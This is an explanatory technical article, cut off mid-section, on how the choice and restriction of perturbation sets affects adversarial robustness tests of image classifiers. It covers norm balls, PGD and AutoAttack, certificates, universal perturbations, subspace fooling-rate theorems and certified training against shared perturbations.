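# Limiting the perturbation set in adversarial robustness tests

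## What a perturbation set is and what a test inside it can show

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep its answer when someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to its input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Researchers have known since 2013 that adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice to a correctly classified photograph can change the program's answer to something unrelated. *Is Certifying ℓ_p Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reprints the standard example, in which a classifier mislabels a panda as a gibbon.

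A robustness test starts with a decision about which changes to the input count. Nobody can test a model against every conceivable change, and a large enough change turns a picture of a panda into a different picture that deserves a different answer. Testers usually allow a change in any direction as long as it is small. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that leaves a search over 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. One line of research tries to shrink the search by assuming that harmful changes have a simpler structure than small changes in general. A tester who knows that structure can search only the changes that have it, but will miss any failures outside that smaller set.

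### The set, the balls and robust accuracy

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns a score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. A perturbation δ is another list of d numbers, added to x so that the classifier receives x + δ. The perturbation set Δ contains all the perturbations that the classifier must withstand. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines a perturbation as successful if it belongs to Δ and the predicted class at x + δ differs from the true label. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in Δ. This definition makes sense only if no perturbation in Δ changes the input's true class, which is why the allowed perturbations are small.

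Most tests measure the size of a perturbation with one of three norms. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A norm ball is the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most a budget ε. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

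A toy example shows how much the measure of perturbation size matters. A classifier labels a two-pixel picture "cat" whenever the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − b is positive, where b is a constant. It correctly classifies four cat pictures, with scores of 0.2, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.9. The test then allows perturbations of size 0.1.

| Ball of radius 0.1 | Worst perturbation | Fall in score | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
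| L1 | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 | 75% |
| L2 | (−0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 | 50% |
| L∞ | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 | 25% |

The same model on the same pictures scores anywhere from 25% to 75%, depending on the perturbation set. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that the largest fall in score a linear estimate predicts inside an Lp ball is ε‖g‖_q, where g is the gradient of the score (here, the vector (3, 4)) and 1/p + 1/q = 1. Dividing the score by the length of the gradient therefore gives a quick estimate of how far an input lies from the point where the answer changes. For the second picture, this margin is 0.45/5 = 0.09, just under the budget, so the picture fails the L2 test.

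### How an attack searches

For a real network, the score is not a straight line and no such table exists. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly over a norm ball is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Testers instead use an attack, a procedure that searches for a successful perturbation.

The methods an attack can use depend on its access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one that assumes full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one that assumes little or no knowledge, though the attacker may be able to send inputs and read the outputs. In robustness testing, the practical difference is that a white-box tester can compute the gradient, which describes how the model's output responds to each pixel, while a black-box tester has to infer it.

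*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard white-box attack.

1. Pick a starting perturbation, usually a random point of Δ.
2. Compute the gradient, at x + δ, of the model's loss, a number that grows as the model does worse on the true label.
3. Take a step that raises the loss. For an L∞ ball, move every pixel value by a fixed amount α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. For an L2 ball, move a fixed distance along the gradient itself.
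4. Return to the allowed set. For an L∞ ball, cut back any pixel change larger than ε; for an L2 ball, shrink the whole perturbation to length ε if it has grown longer.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then start again from another random point. Keep the worst perturbation found.

For the L∞ ball, each round replaces δ with Π_Δ[δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δ, y))], where L is the loss, y is the true label, and Π_Δ projects the result back onto the set Δ.

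To test how well PGD searches the perturbation set, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better, but acknowledged that there might be isolated perturbations with much higher loss that PGD does not find.

Later results give reason for caution about short runs. Huang and colleagues attacked 42 pretrained image models inside the same L2 ball of radius 0.25, first with 10 steps of PGD (about 2 GPU-hours) and then with 200 (about 41 GPU-hours). Under 10 steps, a vision transformer called ViT-B/16 still correctly classified 60.1% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Under 200 steps, that fell to 8.4%. Another transformer, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only 2.0 percentage points. Seventeen of the 42 models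 lost at least 20 points, but accuracy on these images under 10 steps had almost no rank correlation with the later loss (−0.006). Huang and colleagues found a better predictor in the same short runs. They measured how much further the 10-step attack cut the true class's lead over its nearest rival than a single step did, as a fraction of the fall that the gradient predicts. Each model's median for this measure had a rank correlation of +0.811 with the later loss.

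Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value, because every failure the attack finds is real but it may miss others. Testers combine attacks to tighten the bound. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, runs two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, a method that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and a black-box method that needs no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

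### Certificates

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation in the ball changes the model's answer at a given input. Mangal and colleagues call a certifier sound if it never issues a false proof, and complete if it produces an actual adversarial example whenever it fails to certify an input. Most practical certifiers are sound but incomplete, so a failure to certify may only mean that the method couldn't find a proof. Complete certifiers are slow. The state-of-the-art methods that Mangal and colleagues describe could need five minutes per image to decide up to 80% of cases on one small network.

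An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy and a certificate gives a lower bound, though the two can be far apart. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) measured both bounds for small networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, with an L∞ budget of 2/255. A network trained on PGD examples still classified 47.5% of the test images correctly under attack, but the certifiers could verify only 11.5%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. For a network trained specifically to be easy to certify, both figures were 36.2%, so that is its robust accuracy for that perturbation set. But this network classified only 53% of unchanged images correctly, compared with 73% for the PGD-trained network.

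### What happens when the set shrinks

Suppose a tester replaces Δ with a smaller set Δ′ contained in it. If the model classifies an input correctly under every perturbation in Δ, it also does so under every perturbation in Δ′. True robust accuracy is therefore at least as high on Δ′ as on Δ, and if the search is perfect, shrinking the set cannot make the model look less safe and may make it look safer.

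How much safer the model looks depends on which part of the set remains. In the two-pixel example, robust accuracy was 50% over the whole L2 ball. If perturbations are allowed only along the first pixel, the score can fall by 0.3 and robust accuracy rises to 75%. If they are allowed only along (0.8, −0.6), the score does not change and the model looks perfectly robust. If they are allowed only along (0.6, 0.8), the direction of the gradient, robust accuracy is 50%, the same as for the whole ball. A one-dimensional test can therefore miss all of the failures in the full ball or none of them, so the number of dimensions alone does not show how much a test misses.

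Real searches are imperfect, and this complicates the picture in the restricted test's favour. An attack on Δ′ gives an upper bound on robust accuracy over Δ′, and hence over Δ as well, because each failure it finds is also a failure in the larger set:

true accuracy on Δ ≤ true accuracy on Δ′ ≤ measured accuracy on Δ′.

This chain allows the measured accuracy on Δ′ to be lower than the measured accuracy on Δ. That happens when the attack searches the smaller set more effectively, and the gap between 60.1% and 8.4% for ViT-B/16 suggests how much room for improvement an attack can have. The restricted test is then the better test. When the restricted figure is much higher, it is weak evidence about the full ball. A certificate for Δ also covers Δ′, but a certificate for Δ′ does not prove robustness on the rest of Δ.

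### The norm already leaves things out

A norm ball limits which perturbations a test covers, just as any smaller set does. In 2019 Croce and Hein used PGD to attack normally trained networks on four image collections, once inside an L1 ball and once inside an L∞ ball, with radii chosen so that neither ball contained the other. On all four collections, none of the adversarial examples from either attack fell inside the other attack's ball.

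This is less surprising given the budgets, which for CIFAR-10 were 2 for L1 and 2/255 for L∞. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values in an image by 2/255 has an L1 size of about 24, twelve times the L1 budget. A perturbation that uses the whole L1 budget must spread it over at least 255 values to stay inside the L∞ ball, but L1 attacks tend to concentrate it on a few. The finding describes where the attacks ended up and does not prove that the region inside both balls is free of failures. L2 and L∞ overlapped more. On the two simplest datasets, every L2 example fell inside the L∞ ball, and on CIFAR-10, 16% did.

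The same consequence appears in networks far stronger than those small ones. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 model trained against L∞ perturbations. The model's robust accuracy was 66.5% in the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 and 9.1% in the L1 ball of radius 12. Testing only in the L∞ ball would not have revealed the low accuracy in the L1 ball.

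Current benchmarks fix the perturbation set. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, uses L∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 186 models across these four tracks. The best model on the CIFAR-10 L∞ track reached 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on unchanged images.

One reason to test within a fixed norm ball is convenience, since the ball is precisely defined and makes hundreds of models comparable. Mangal and colleagues add that nobody can write down a general definition of when two images look alike. A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool it along with the classifier. Mangal and colleagues regard robustness in a norm ball as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, and Croce and colleagues similarly call it necessary but not sufficient.

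Critics object that the ball is too weak, because real attackers have no reason to respect a pixel budget, and too strong, because it allows them complete control over every pixel. Mangal and colleagues report this objection and argue against it. Rotating a picture by a few degrees doesn't change its meaning but may change nearly every pixel value by a large amount. The choice of ε is also somewhat arbitrary. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking.

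The argument for testing inside a tiny ball seems sound, because a model that fails there has something wrong with it, whatever real attackers do. But the argument supports testing the whole ball as a minimum. A test on part of the ball checks less than that, so it needs its own justification, usually a claim that harmful perturbations are "low-dimensional".

### Three meanings of "low-dimensional"

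Researchers use the phrase for at least three different things.

One is the matrix rank of a single perturbation. Lay the perturbation out as a grid of numbers, one grid per colour channel, and count the nonzero singular values, which is roughly the number of independent row patterns needed to build it. *Example: vertical stripes, where every row of the grid is the same, have rank 1.*

Another kind of perturbation set is a shared linear subspace, spanned by k fixed directions in input space and used for many different inputs. For example, a tester might mix ten noise patterns in any proportions but have to use the same ten for every photograph. The extreme case, k = 1, is close to a universal perturbation, a single pattern that changes the prediction on many images.

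The last is a curved family, in which a few settings generate all the perturbations, but adding two perturbations together gives one outside the family. For example, the rotations of a photograph all depend on one number, the angle. Averaging a photograph with its rotated copy gives a double exposure, which no angle produces.

None of these structures implies the others. A rank-1 perturbation of a 32-by-32 channel takes 63 free numbers to describe instead of 1,024, but each image may have its own rank-1 perturbation, and together these can span all 1,024 dimensions. Conversely, adding the same random noise pattern to every image uses only one direction, but the pattern almost certainly has full rank. Evidence that perturbations have low rank is therefore not evidence that inputs share directions, and experiments on one structure don't support a test that relies on another.

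Mądry and colleagues raised an early objection to the subspace claim. In their PGD experiments, they found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and the overall correlation with the gradient weakened as the perturbations grew. They concluded that the subspace view did not capture the full range of attacks. This is evidence against the claim that a subspace built from gradients at clean images contains all failures, but it does not refute the weaker claim that a subspace contains many of them.

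### What changes when the model is deployed

So far, we have assumed that the tester has the network on their own machine. A deployed model is usually accessed through an interface, which changes the search more than the definitions.

Testers can make only a limited number of queries. In the comparison by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes through a model, many of them backward passes that compute gradients, which no public interface offers. A tester without gradients can estimate one by slightly changing each pixel value in turn, but a single step on a 224-by-224 colour image takes about 150,000 queries. When queries are limited, a smaller search space can make a test stronger because the tester can cover more of it.

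An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can still build perturbations on a substitute network and hope that they transfer. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transferred attacks. The model was equally fragile in both cases, and the 18-point difference came only from what the attacker did not know. NIST describes white-box attacks as the way to test for the worst case and black-box attacks as the more practical threat.

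A deployed system may resize, crop, compress or round an image before the network receives it, so the tester has to say whether δ is added before or after those steps. Rounding, for example, can completely remove a perturbation added before it. Huang and colleagues ran a second set of attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.375/255, less than half of one brightness level. If the original pixel values sit on the usual 256 levels, saving the attacked image as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds away every one of those changes. Rounding inside the model causes a different problem, since it can reduce the gradient to zero, and PGD uses the gradient to choose its steps. Croce and colleagues exclude such models from RobustBench, along with randomised ones, because standard attacks would overstate their robustness. A leaderboard figure for a network alone is therefore weak evidence about a system that adds preprocessing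 to the same network.

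## Directions shared by many inputs

A test that searches the same few directions for every input makes sense only if the same directions cause errors on different inputs. The first strong evidence that they do came from *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), in which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues tested the extreme case of a single direction by looking for one faint pattern that would change a classifier's answer on most photographs. They attacked six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

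The method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues starts with a blank pattern v and goes through a set of photographs one at a time. If adding v to a photograph doesn't change the network's answer, the method finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to v, and shrinks v to fit the budget if it is too large. It makes several passes, until v fools a large enough share of the set. The researchers used 10,000 photographs and an L∞ budget of 10/255, which is 2.5 times RobustBench's budget for ImageNet. They then added v to 50,000 new photographs and measured the fooling rate, the share whose predicted class changed.

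| Network | Fooled by its own pattern | Fooled by VGG-19's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |

The last column shows that a pattern computed on one network also works on others. An attacker who had only VGG-19 could fool each of the other five networks on more than half of the photographs without querying any of them first.

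No single pattern captures all of this weakness, though. When the researchers shuffled the photographs and ran the search again, they got a different pattern, nearly at right angles to the first (the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1). They also tried to repair VGG-F by training it further on photographs with ten such patterns mixed in. A new pattern computed for the repaired network still fooled it 76.2% of the time, and 80.0% after a second round of repair. Testing the repaired network only against the ten old patterns would probably have made it look much safer than it was.

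### Gradients that point the same way

One perturbation may work on thousands of unrelated images because those images share directions in which a small change alters the network's answer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took many photographs and found, for each, the smallest perturbation that changes CaffeNet's answer. That perturbation points straight at the decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes. The researchers scaled the perturbations to length 1, combined them into a matrix and computed its singular values, which show how much of the collection each of a ranked list of directions accounts for. The values fell quickly compared with those for random vectors, so a small number of directions accounted for much of the collection.

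The researchers then kept the top 100 directions and drew one random mixture of them, with an L2 length of 2,000 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 (about 4% of the length of an average image). This mixture fooled the network on 38% of photographs not used to find the directions. A random pattern of the same length from the whole space fooled it on 10%, and the computed universal perturbation fooled it on 85%. A tester who searched the 100 directions separately for each photograph would find more failures than the 38% suggests, because that figure comes from one random mixture used on every photograph.

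In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) use this observation to compute the pattern without going through the photographs. They derive it from singular vectors of the network's Jacobian matrices, which describe how its internal features respond to each pixel. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies a version of this idea to neural networks that recover messages from noisy signals.

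### Fooling rate, margin and alignment

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when a shared subspace must contain many failures. They consider a classifier with two classes, which answers "positive" when its score f(x) is above zero. The attacker chooses a k-dimensional subspace V and may then add to each positive input any perturbation in V with an L2 length of at most ε. The fooling rate FR(V; ε) is the share of positive inputs that the attacker can turn negative:

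FR(V; ε) = P( f(X + v) ≤ 0 for some v in V with ‖v‖ ≤ ε | f(X) > 0 ).

The inputs share only V, and the perturbation can differ from input to input. Even with k = 1, the attacker can choose the sign and length for each input, so the set allows slightly more than a single universal perturbation does. The fooling rate compares the model's answer after the perturbation with its answer before, rather than with the true label, so it is close to one minus robust accuracy only for accurate models.

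Two quantities largely determine the fooling rate. One is the margin, m(x) = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, the estimated distance to the decision boundary. The other is the alignment of V with the gradient. Let η(x) be the gradient at x scaled to length 1, and let Π_V η(x) be the part of it that lies inside V. The alignment is the length ‖Π_V η(x)‖, which runs from 0 to 1. Dohmatob and colleagues call a subspace (α, δ)-viable if

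P( ‖Π_V η(X)‖ ≥ α | f(X) > 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

In words, the alignment is at least α for all but a share δ of the positive inputs.

For a linear classifier, these quantities give the exact answer. The best the attacker can do inside V is to follow the part of the gradient that lies there. A step of length s then lowers the score by s × alignment × ‖∇f‖, so the score reaches zero when

s = margin / alignment.

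Suppose an input lies 0.5 from the decision boundary and the budget is 1. A test over the whole ball finds a failure. If V has an alignment of 0.1 with the gradient, the nearest failure inside V is 5 away, beyond the budget, so a test restricted to V passes the input as robust. If the alignment is 0, no perturbation in V of any length changes the answer. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the first pixel has an alignment of 3/5 = 0.6 with the gradient, so allowing changes only to that pixel increases the distance to the second picture's nearest failure from 0.09 to 0.15.

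The tester could compensate by dividing the budget by the alignment. But with an alignment of 0.1, this makes perturbations ten times as long, which may change what the picture shows. The test would then count some correct answers as failures.

### When the score is curved

A neural network's gradient changes as the attacker moves away from the original input, so the linear formula needs some protection. The main theorem of Dohmatob and colleagues assumes two things:

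- **Smoothness.** Moving a distance r changes the gradient by at most L·r.
- **Strong gradients.** At least a share 1 − γ of the positive inputs have a gradient of length β or more.

If V is (α, δ)-viable and ε is at most αβ/L, then

FR(V; ε) ≥ P( m(X) ≤ αε/2 | f(X) > 0 ) − δ − γ.

For a random subspace, the left side is the average over all draws of V.

The proof considers an attacker who moves along the gradient's projection onto V. Let p be the length of this projection. Without curvature, a step of length s would lower the score by ps. Curvature can reduce this decrease by at most Ls²/2. When s is at most p/L, that reduction is no more than half of ps, so the step lowers the score by at least ps/2, which is where the theorem's factor of one half comes from. With longer steps, curvature may cancel more than half of the decrease, and eventually all of it.

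The theorem is false without the limit on ε. Dohmatob and colleagues mention the case where the negative region is a ball, and a version in the plane can be checked by hand. Suppose the classifier labels points negative inside a disc of radius 1 around the origin, with f(x) = (‖x‖² − 1)/2, and the attacker can move only horizontally. At the point (3, 2), the gradient is also (3, 2), the alignment is 3/√13, or about 0.83, and the margin is 6/√13, or about 1.66. Without the limit, the theorem would imply that a budget of 4 is enough. But as the attacker moves left, the score falls for only 3 units, as far as (0, 2), and then rises again. The path stays at height 2 and never meets the disc, so no budget is enough. Here L is 1 and the gradient has length √13, so αβ/L is 3, which is the distance at which the score stops falling.

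Poorly aligned subspaces need a larger ε to reach a given failure, but this limit means the theorem holds for them only at smaller ε. The largest margin the theorem covers is α²β/(2L), which is proportional to the square of the alignment. This maximum is about 31 times smaller for a subspace with an alignment of 0.09 than for one with an alignment of 0.5.

A second theorem replaces smoothness with the assumption that the gradient changes by at most θ anywhere within a distance R of an input. For budgets up to R, the threshold αε/2 becomes (α − θ/β)ε, provided that α is greater than θ/β. Dohmatob and colleagues show that the theorem applies to wide networks with random inner weights and, using earlier results, to two-layer networks whose weights barely move during training. They say they cannot yet extend the theory to fully trained networks, so for the models used in practice the bound is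 a prediction to check against attacks.

All of this shows that a well-aligned subspace contains failures. A tester worried about missing failures needs the opposite result, that a poorly aligned subspace contains few of them. Dohmatob and colleagues have one, but only for convex f, a score that curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. If the alignment is at most α̃ at every positive input, then

FR(V; ε) ≤ P( m(X) ≤ α̃ε | f(X) > 0 ).

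A convex function never drops below its tangent, so the score cannot fall faster than the gradient predicts. With α̃ = 0.1 and ε = 1, only inputs with margins of 0.1 or less can fail inside V. For linear classifiers, the upper bound equals the exact formula, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

The score of a trained network is generally not convex in the input pixels. It can curve down towards a failure even in a direction where the gradient at the original input is zero. Consistent with this, Mądry and colleagues observed that some successful perturbations point partly against that gradient. Low alignment with the gradient therefore does not prove that a subspace is free of failures, or that an attack within it has found all the failures in the ball.

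### Random subspaces and gradient subspaces

The simplest way to choose V is at random. The squared length of a unit gradient is spread over d dimensions, so a random k-dimensional subspace captures about k/d of that squared length, and the alignment is about √(k/d). Dohmatob and colleagues state precisely that for any t between 0 and √(k/d), a random k-dimensional subspace is (√(k/d) − t, 2e^(−t²d/2))-viable.

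For a 224-by-224 colour image, d is 150,528. A random subspace with 1% of those dimensions (k = 1,505) has an alignment of about 0.1. With t = 0.01, the alignment is at least 0.09 with a probability of about 0.999. An attacker restricted to this subspace therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long. This helps explain why black-box attacks need so few queries. Dohmatob and colleagues cite one such attack, SimBA, which changes as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates of an ImageNet image and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time.

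They also work through a linear classifier on Gaussian data, with a decision boundary that passes through the origin. With k = √d random dimensions and a perturbation budget of ε = d^(1/4), the product of alignment and budget is 1, and about 68% of positive inputs lie within that distance of the boundary. For d = 150,528, this means 388 random dimensions and a perturbation of length 20, while a typical input has a length of 388. An attacker free to use every dimension would get the same 68% with a perturbation of length 1. A test restricted to the 388 dimensions would find only about 4% of positive inputs fragile at that length.

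A single random direction has a much lower alignment, about 1/√d, or 1/388. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that a random pattern would need a length of about 20,000 to change CaffeNet's answer on most photographs. By the formula above, this puts the nearest boundary about 50 away. The universal perturbation had a length of 2,000, which is a tenth of the random pattern's length but still about 40 times that of a perturbation made for one photograph. Universal perturbations show that inputs share weaknesses, but they are a poor guide to how small a change can fool a network on a given picture.

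In an earlier version of their paper, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) also proved that one random direction can be enough to fool a classifier on most inputs. If the positive inputs fill a ball evenly, shifting all of them in that direction by a fraction ε of the ball's radius turns at least 1 − e^(−ε²d/8) of them negative. For d = 150,528, a shift of 4% of the radius would fool the classifier on practically every input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried random patterns about 4% as long as the images, but these had a fooling rate of 10%. Photographs evidently do not fill their class regions evenly, so the result has little bearing on image classifiers.

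The alternative to a random subspace is to build V from the gradients themselves. Collect the scaled gradients η of many inputs, average the matrices ηηᵀ, and take the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each gradient has length 1, so the eigenvalues add up to 1, and the sum of the first k, written s_k, is the share of the gradients' variation that V captures. It is also the average squared alignment. For any α below √s_k, Dohmatob and colleagues prove that V is (α, δ)-viable with

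δ = (1 − s_k)/(1 − α²).

Suppose a share q of the inputs has an alignment below α. Their squared alignments are at most α², and those of the other inputs are at most 1, so the average s_k is at most qα² + (1 − q). Solving for q gives the formula.

If V captures 90% of the variation, δ for α = 0.5 is 0.1/0.75, or about 0.13, so at least 87% of the inputs have an alignment of 0.5 or more. If V captures only 50%, δ is about 0.67 and the guarantee covers a third of the inputs. The theorem subtracts δ from the fooling rate. Suppose that 70% of the inputs have margins of at most 0.5, that all gradients are strong (γ = 0), and that a budget of 2 is within the limit. The guaranteed fooling rate is then about 57% if V captures 90% of the variation, and about 3% if it captures 50%.

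These guarantees depend on measuring s_k properly. One easy mistake is to subtract the average gradient first, as in the usual definition of a covariance matrix, when the proof requires the uncentred matrix. In a linear classifier all the gradients are identical, so subtracting their average leaves zero and removes the one direction that matters. Dohmatob and colleagues subtracted the average in their experiments.

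The other mistake is to measure s_k on the same inputs that produced the subspace. Any 1,000 gradients lie in a subspace of at most 1,000 dimensions, so even if they were pure noise, the top 100 eigenvectors would capture at least 10% of their variation. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, those eigenvectors would capture only about 0.07% of the variation of new noise gradients. The tester has to check the alignment on fresh inputs, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in effect did when they tested their 100 directions on new photographs.

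### How well the theory holds up in experiments

Dohmatob and colleagues tested their bounds mostly on small problems. They ran PGD inside random subspaces against two-layer networks with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, using simulated data whose label depended on a single coordinate. They did the same with LeNet, a small image network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 8s in the MNIST dataset. The measured fooling rates always exceeded the predicted lower bounds, sometimes by a clear margin. To compute these predictions, they set θ to 0 and R to infinity, which treats the network as linear. The results suggest that curvature did little to protect these networks, but the researchers did not check whether the theorem's conditions held.

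For the gradient-based subspace, they computed 1,000 gradients, took the top eigenvector and used it as a universal direction on separate test inputs. The largest eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and the fooling rate rose quickly with the budget. The bounds also held for a LeNet trained on adversarial examples, which was only slightly harder to fool, and for a larger network on CIFAR-10. The largest inputs tested had 3,072 dimensions, and the theory covers only two classes, so the experiments don't show how much of the variation a few directions capture in a modern network with 150,528 input dimensions.

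In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of subspace directly on a larger problem. They attacked DreamerV3, a program that learns to control simulated bodies and play video games from screen images with 12,288 pixel values. They ran PGD on 600 frames to lower the program's estimate of its future reward, and kept the 32 directions that best summarised the resulting perturbations. On new frames, they searched only combinations of those 32 directions, with an L∞ limit of 24/255. The table shows how far the reward fell when the program had to make a simulated figure walk.

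| Search space | Fall in reward |
|---|---|
| 32 directions from estimates of future reward | 26.07% |
| 32 random directions | 6.90% |
| 32 directions from predictions of immediate reward | 4.84% |
| All 12,288 pixel values | 12.61% |

Three of these searches have the same number of dimensions, but the best did about four to five times as much damage as the other two. A random 32-dimensional subspace has an expected alignment of only about 0.05 here, so its weak result is unsurprising. The third row shows that using gradients is not enough if they are gradients of the wrong quantity.

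In the last row, a restricted search beat a full one. The full search could have used the same perturbations, but PGD failed to find them, perhaps because it works one frame at a time and lowers an estimate of the reward rather than the reward itself. The 32-direction attack also smoothed its perturbations over time, which the full search did not, but it did slightly better without smoothing (26.84%). These results are averages over five runs of one task.

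In the same experiments, using 32 directions instead of one sometimes made a large difference. A universal perturbation, which adds one fixed pattern to every frame, cut the walking reward by 23.25%, nearly as much as the 32 directions did. On the video game Pong, it cut the score by 14.29%, compared with 85.71% for the 32 directions. Testing with only a universal perturbation would have been reasonable for the walking program but would have greatly understated the Pong program's vulnerability.

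Neither result shows how many failures lie outside a good subspace. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, come closer to measuring this, but their subspace is not shared across inputs. They compute it separately for each MNIST image from the network's weights and the units that the image activates. When they removed the part of each adversarial perturbation that lay in this subspace, the attack's success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing a random subspace of the same size lowered it only to 25.42%. Most of the attack's success therefore depended on the chosen directions, but about a third remained without them. This probably underestimates the failures outside the subspace, because they tested only what remained of existing perturbations, and a new search outside the subspace could find more.

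### Certified training against a shared perturbation

Ruling out a shared perturbation requires a certificate, since an attack can only show that one exists. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) introduced the first certificates for this case in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*. They point out that ordinary certificates underestimate robustness here because they allow a different perturbation for each input. For example, one picture might be misclassified only when the attacker adds a pattern u, and another only when the attacker subtracts it. An attacker who can perturb each picture differently defeats both, giving a robust accuracy of 0%, but one who must use the same perturbation for both can defeat only one, so robust accuracy is 50%.

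*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) introduces CITRUS, a training method based on this difference. A perturbation is a shared threat only if it harms at least two inputs. For each batch of five images, CITRUS therefore finds a harmful perturbation for every image. It then trains the network to classify each image correctly under the perturbations found for the other four, but not its own. To cover nearby perturbations, it draws a small box around each one, computes the range of scores the network could produce anywhere in the box, and penalises the worst scores in that range.

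The table compares results on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. SABR and TAPS are older certified training methods that protect each image against its own worst perturbation. The method in the last row trains on universal perturbations found by attacks, without certificates.

| Training method | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy under one shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| SABR | 52.38% | 41.57% |
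| TAPS | 52.82% | 40.90% |
| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |
| CITRUS, adding each image's own perturbation | 50.24% | 40.06% |
| Universal adversarial training | 94.91% | 1.51% |

At this budget, CITRUS is about ten points more accurate than the older methods on unchanged images but slightly behind them on certified accuracy. At the smaller budget of 2/255, it leads on both. The fourth row shows that the gain comes from requiring robustness only to a shared perturbation, since it vanishes once each image also has to withstand its own. The verifier is incomplete, so the last network's true accuracy under a universal perturbation may be much higher than the 1.51% in the table.

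Xu and Singh get the guarantee by running this verifier after training. Training alone does not provide one, because the small boxes leave parts of the perturbation set uncovered. The verifier takes the test images in groups of five and finds a lower bound on how many stay correctly classified under the worst perturbation shared by that group. The average over all groups is also a lower bound for the whole test set, since a perturbation shared by every image cannot lower a group's accuracy more than that group's own worst perturbation does. For CITRUS, no single perturbation within 8/255, in any direction, can push accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images below 39.88%.

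That is a stronger claim than any test on a fixed list of patterns can support. But an attacker who makes a separate perturbation for each image can still do much more damage. Xu and Singh argue that such attackers are often unrealistic, because it is hard to compute a new perturbation for every input in real time. They also warn that their method could create a false sense of security where such attacks are feasible. They are feasible against a web service that accepts uploaded pictures, for example, because the attacker can spend hours on one file before sending it.

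The 39.88% also applies only to the images the verifier checked. Zeng and colleagues developed error bounds that extend the result from a random sample to the population it came from. Images from a different source, such as a new camera, belong to another population, so the tester would need to certify a new sample.

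## Perturbations of low matrix rank on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

An attacker who can tailor a perturbation to each image can use directions that other inputs don't share. A tester can still shrink the perturbation set by limiting the matrix rank of each perturbation, which is roughly the number of row patterns needed to build it. These patterns can differ from image to image, so the limit assumes nothing about what inputs have in common.

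### Singular values

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any N-by-M matrix A as a sum of simple components,

A = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s_R u_R v_Rᵀ,

where R is the smaller of N and M. Each vᵢ is a row pattern of length 1. Each uᵢ is a column of length 1 that sets how strongly the pattern appears in each row. The singular value sᵢ, which is never negative, gives the strength of the whole component. The row patterns are at right angles to one another, and so are the columns. By convention, the strongest component comes first.

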